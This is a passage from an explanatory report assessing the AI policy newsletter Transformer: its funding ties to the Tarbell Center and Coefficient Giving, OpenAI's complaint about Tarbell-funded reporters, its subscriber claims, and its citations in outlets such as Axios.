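
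He made this case without mentioning Tallinn's or Moskovitz's investments. Transformer's rules didn't require him to, because he wasn't reporting on a funder and none of the people he quoted appears to work for one. He did quote Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviewed Tarbell for donors the year before and was mildly in favour of giving it more money. This shows how closely connected people in this field are, but it isn't a conflict under the rules, or a serious one by any standard.

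Hashim criticized Anthropic while the company was trying to win over Congress. One would expect gentler coverage if investments in Anthropic were steering Transformer. Some opponents of regulation argue that strict rules secretly help Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, but Hashim was attacking the rules that Anthropic had written for itself.

The article is weaker evidence of Hashim's independence from the AI safety movement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were also saying the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim was agreeing with most of his sources, and quite possibly with his funders. The March feature is better evidence, because the reporter included the views of people who think the movement and its main funder are part of the problem.

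### The dispute over Tarbell's fellows

The most prominent dispute over Tarbell's funding involved a reporter at NBC News. In autumn 2025, NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. The company didn't dispute the facts, but it objected that Tarbell was paying the reporter, a fellow, and that the story included one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

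The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of the money in Trace, so it's hard to believe it bought the story. But readers should have known about the funding from the start, and OpenAI was right to say so, whatever its motives.

Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell never directs its fellows' coverage, and that it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, said that Coefficient was not involved in coverage decisions. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the Verge's owner told Tani that the fellows worked under those newsrooms' own editors. Tani thought the fellows had done good work, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he still advised editors to think twice about hosting journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

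At about the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner made a broader accusation. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common topics. It gave no count and didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who also write a lot about AI's dangers. Its examples included students cheating and data centres using too much energy, which are ordinary news stories rather than particular obsessions of effective altruists. The review shows that the fellows often wrote about AI's problems, but not that they did so because of Tarbell's money.

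Crosson gave the Examiner much the same answer about independence, and mentioned a "wide range of perspectives". Tarbell's fundraising appeal complicates that defence. In it, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons newsrooms fail to cover the subject properly, and looks forward to every major newsroom having reporters who understand the large risks. Tarbell can let its fellows write what they like and still hope to change what newspapers cover through which fellows it chooses and how it trains them.

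The complaint about hidden funding largely doesn't apply to Transformer. Its About page names its publisher and main funder and states its beliefs beside them, whereas an NBC viewer had no reason to suspect that a charity was paying the reporter. Transformer would also probably have disclosed the institute's money without prompting, since its March feature treated donors to Tarbell as donors to itself, including a couple who had given about $10,500.

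In another respect, the objection is stronger against Transformer than against the fellows, whose main defence was that somebody else edited them. Editors at NBC and Bloomberg don't depend on Tarbell for their jobs and could reject a slanted story. Hashim and his colleagues all work for a Tarbell project funded mainly by Coefficient, so nobody outside that arrangement checks an article before it appears. Readers have to rely on the staff's integrity and on the written rules, which don't require staff to disclose a funder's investments.

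As of late 2026, there is little sign of a new complaint about Tarbell or Transformer on the scale of OpenAI's. When Tarbell announced its $10 million programme, Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". The grants may revive the argument, because they will give Tarbell a much larger presence in other newsrooms. They also create a new kind of conflict of interest for Transformer, whose reporters may write about, or compete with, outlets that their own publisher funds. The ethics guide has no rule about disclosing this.

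## Who reads Transformer and what others make of it

Transformer has a small readership, which it describes as influential. Hashim had several hundred people on his private list before the launch. When Transformer relaunched in September 2025, he thanked "thousands" of subscribers. By April 2026 it had more than 11,000 and was aiming for at least 20,000 by the end of the year. It doesn't seem to have published a count since.

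All these figures come from Transformer's own posts, which were meant to attract readers or staff. They are probably accurate, since email software shows publishers how many subscribers they have, but they don't measure readership very well. Subscribing is free and takes only an email address, and Transformer hasn't said how many subscribers open the emails. The count also misses people who read forwarded copies. Every briefing invites them to subscribe, and one subscriber in a government office might forward it to a whole team.

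Transformer also bought some of its growth, so word of mouth doesn't explain all of it. The April advertisement mentions "ongoing LinkedIn campaigns" but not what they cost or how many subscribers they brought in. LinkedIn lets advertisers target people by employer and job title, so a subscriber who came through an advert could easily be the kind of official Transformer wants.

To reach its ambitious target for 2026, Transformer had to add about 9,000 subscribers in eight and a half months, or more than 1,000 a month. If the "thousands" of subscribers it had at the relaunch meant 2,000, it had been adding nearly 1,300 a month until April, but if it meant 5,000, the rate was under 900. The new head of audience wasn't due to start until the summer.

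In the briefing of 23 October, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) announced that Transformer was leaving the Tarbell Center to become an independent organisation. The split should make it less awkward for Transformer to report on Tarbell. The three also asked foundations for money, which gave them a good reason to publish a new subscriber figure, but they called the list "enviable" and gave no number. If Transformer had already passed 20,000 subscribers, they would probably have told potential donors, though the announcement was short and the deadline was still two months away.

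Readers rarely respond publicly. On the web, three briefings by Hashim and colleagues from that autumn showed seven or eight likes each and at most two comments. That is very few for a list of over 11,000, but it's a poor guide to readership. Most subscribers get the briefing by email, and a Senate aide has little reason to publicly like an article about their boss.

### Officials, companies and journalists

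When Filan interviewed Hashim in the autumn of 2024, he said he understood that pork farmers could get a weekly newsletter full of pork statistics, written for people deep in the business, and he wondered why AI had so little like it. Transformer is fairly close to what he described. A trade publication like that can matter with very few readers if they are the right ones. A subscriber list of 11,000 could include an aide to each of the 535 voting members of Congress, and those aides would make up only about 5% of it.

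Transformer made its boldest claim about its audience in a late 2025 job advertisement for a policy reporter. According to the advertisement, senior American and British officials subscribed, as did "leaders" at all the big AI companies and influential people in universities, think tanks and the media. It named nobody, which is reasonable because subscribers expect privacy. Presumably the staff recognised some names and worked out others from their email addresses, though a government address doesn't usually show how senior someone is.

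The claim could also be true with only one subscriber at each of half a dozen companies, and "leaders" could mean chief executives or the heads of policy teams. The October 2026 announcement was more modest, listing "staff across Congress, the executive branch, and frontier AI companies" and leaving out the British government. The new wording is easier to believe, though it doesn't mean that Transformer had lost important readers. AI companies and congressional offices employ people to follow this sort of news, and many of them would subscribe to Transformer even if they disliked it.

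The best public evidence about Transformer's readership concerns Congress. Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Lori Trahan both wrote for its series on the 2028 election. Neither could have hoped to reach many voters through it, so they probably valued its readers for the positions they hold. Writing for a publication doesn't prove that a politician reads it, but both offices had come across Transformer before. Trahan's aide had talked to Hashim about her bill in June, and in October Irwin had written about a new AI job in Moran's office. Transformer contains no comparable example for senior British officials or the leaders of AI companies.

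In 2024, Hashim told Filan more casually that "lots" of people in AI and lots of journalists read the newsletter, and "quite a lot" of policymakers. Policymakers may then have been the smallest of the three groups, although the newsletter was meant for them. The balance may have shifted since, because by April 2026 Transformer was reporting particular growth in Washington.

### Citations in other outlets

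The journalists on the list matter because they can carry a story to far more people than Transformer reaches. Transformer said in its late 2025 advertisement that The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times, Politico, Axios, The Verge, Vox and TechCrunch had cited its work in its first 18 months. The October 2026 announcement claimed "regular citations" from The New York Times, The New Yorker and The Washington Post. Neither document names the articles. A citation can be anything from credit for a scoop to a passing link, so these lists are weaker evidence than they seem.

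One easily traced citation concerns New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency bill that the state legislature passed in 2025. In December, Lapowsky reported for Transformer, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an…*, that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with wording from SB 53, a California law that people in the field generally considered milder. Lapowsky relied on two sources who had seen the governor's edits.

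Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) followed on 11 December and said that "the news was first reported in Transformer". Axios appears to have had its own source, who said the rewrite weakened the bill's rules on disclosing catastrophic risks. It also got a statement from Hochul's spokesperson, who said the governor was still reviewing the legislation. Because Axios did its own reporting on the same events, its credit to Transformer is worth much more than a link.

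Hochul's final law isn't an exact copy of California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. But both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Lapowsky had reported only on the governor's proposal.

The scoop shows that Transformer can get important information before larger rivals. Some of the credit belongs to Lapowsky's own contacts, since she is a freelancer and Transformer hadn't yet hired Irwin to cover policy full time. Applications for Irwin's job had closed eight days before the Axios story, so the story can't be one of the citations in the job advertisement. If the advertisement was accurate, Axios had cited Transformer at least once before.

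In September 2026, The Guardian published an opinion article by Hashim attacking President Trump's position on AI. Hashim mentioned the article in that week's briefing. Its publication suggests that an editor outside the AI safety world thought his argument deserved a general audience, though publishing Hashim's opinion is different from citing Transformer's reporting.

Hashim's own example of an article that drew attention is an older one, in which he and the journalist Garrison Lovely examined what he called "very misleading claims" about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. The claims came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hashim told Filan that the article got "quite a lot of attention". He also said that lots of people had already been discussing the claims on Twitter and that he wanted to set out the facts properly.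 So at least some of the attention probably came from people already following the debate over the bill, and it doesn't show whether they found the article fair.

### What outsiders have said about it

There is little independent assessment of Transformer's journalism. Filan ended the interview by telling listeners to "definitely check out" the newsletter. The recommendation seems sincere, but he gave no reasons for it, and hosts often praise a guest's work as they sign off. Filan is also part of the field that Transformer covers. The interview took place at a workshop for AI alignment researchers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work, helped pay for the episode.

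In Transformer's launch post, Hashim wrote that many readers of his private email had told him it was their favourite AI newsletter. They may well have meant it, but they were professional contacts speaking to its author, and anyone who found it slanted or dull could easily have said nothing.

The sharper criticism in print is about Tarbell and its fellows. Neither Tani's articles nor the Washington Examiner's review assessed Transformer's own reporting.

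Even a larger set of opinions would be hard to use, because most people who know the subject well enough to catch Transformer's mistakes are people it writes about or relies on as sources, and some share its main funder. For example, a safety researcher who praised it might be paid by Coefficient Giving, and a critic at Andreessen Horowitz would work for a firm that Hashim has accused of misleading the public.
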